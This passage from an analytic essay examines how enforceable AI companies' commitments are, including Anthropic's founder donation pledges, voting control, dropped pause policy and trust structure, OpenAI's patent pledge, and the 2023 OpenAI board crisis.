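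After that, the listing does not oblige them to sell. Under the Founders Pledge, a founder who never sells may never owe anything. A promise to donate 80% of one's wealth is similarly weak unless it sets a deadline. The Giving Pledge's record suggests that many people with no earlier deadline will still hold most of their money decades later.

Outsiders will find the founders' pledge easier to check now that their holdings are on record, and later filings should show whether those holdings shrink. But a founder could also have sold shares and kept the money, so the founders would also have to publish what they gave and to whom.

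Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares, if transfer restrictions allowed it, and still outvote the public. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a company the founders own together holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. This removes the loss of votes as an objection to divestment.

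### Promises about patents and pausing

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge protects people who do not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help others do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The first two conditions are ordinary, but the third could cover much more than the fraud or cyberattacks OpenAI may have had in mind. A competitor that wins OpenAI's customers also harms it in a sense, and a researcher who publishes a way around its safeguards might too.

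OpenAI's patent pledge does not list any patents, give an end date or cover what happens if OpenAI sells a patent. As with Moderna's pledge, a company that wanted to rely on it would be safer with a signed licence.

Anthropic had pledged to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge concerned conduct rather than money, but keeping it could have cost the company far more than a donation. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Because the pledge was part of Anthropic's own policy, the company could change it without anyone else's consent.

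A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the most capable models may soon come from less careful companies. But the developer making this argument also keeps its customers if the argument is accepted, and it knew it had competitors when it made the original promise.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new promise, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and would not bend to "business or political pressure". Three weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself. It would accept embedded evaluators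 even if other companies did not, but would accept other measures only if they applied to the whole industry.

The two positions are compatible, because a company can delay one model for more tests without slowing down overall. But Amodei's promise doesn't depend on any condition that an outsider could check. Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough, so nobody can show that it broke the promise by deciding too soon.

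A long pause would also be expensive. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its cash at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing and a private sale of shares, totaled roughly $237 billion. That would cover the coming year's payments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the full commitment. The rest must come from customers or investors, who might lose interest if the company stopped releasing better models.

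### Whether investors and founders win in the end

Weiss doubts that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's reliably protect the public. He thinks formal rights, such as board seats, matter less than control over what a start-up needs to survive, including money, computing power and expert staff. People appointed to protect the public may give in to pressure, and they may also make worse decisions than the founders because they know less about the technology.

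*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Within three days, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI that had assured them of jobs. Altman was back by 22 November with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. The employees objected partly on grounds of competence, saying the board was incapable of overseeing OpenAI.

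The end of the profit cap also fits Weiss's argument, since investors reportedly made their money conditional on its removal. But the best reply to him comes from the same negotiations. OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's control, and the attorneys general got it to keep that control and accept conditions on safety. They could do this because OpenAI's founders had chosen to make it a charity. Charity status did not preserve the cap, but it gave a say to officials who did not need OpenAI's money or computers. An ordinary company could have dropped both the cap and non-profit control without state review.

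Weiss also argues that ordinary company law gives directors enough freedom to put safety first. A sale of the company may be an exception. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, they would have had to accept, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price.

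At Anthropic, the founders' power is more of a concern than the investors'. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of its seven directors. These directors can therefore outvote the others, which the holders of Apollo Research's mission seats cannot do. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who like them own a great deal of stock, take their side. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body concerned with good governance than one devoted to AI safety.

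The founders' votes protect Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want it to cut spending on safety, but not from the founders' own interest in the share price. An 80% pledge that nobody can enforce is weak protection against that interest. The arrangement would eventually favour the trust. If fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and the special share then disappears without payment.

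Weiss concludes that policymakers should look at who holds power in each company and not treat these structures as a model for everyone. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would partly address Weiss's concern that unusual structures drive investors away, because they could not avoid the committee by choosing a different start-up. The law would have helped OpenAI's board less in 2023, because employees were threatening to join Microsoft, which is not a start-up.
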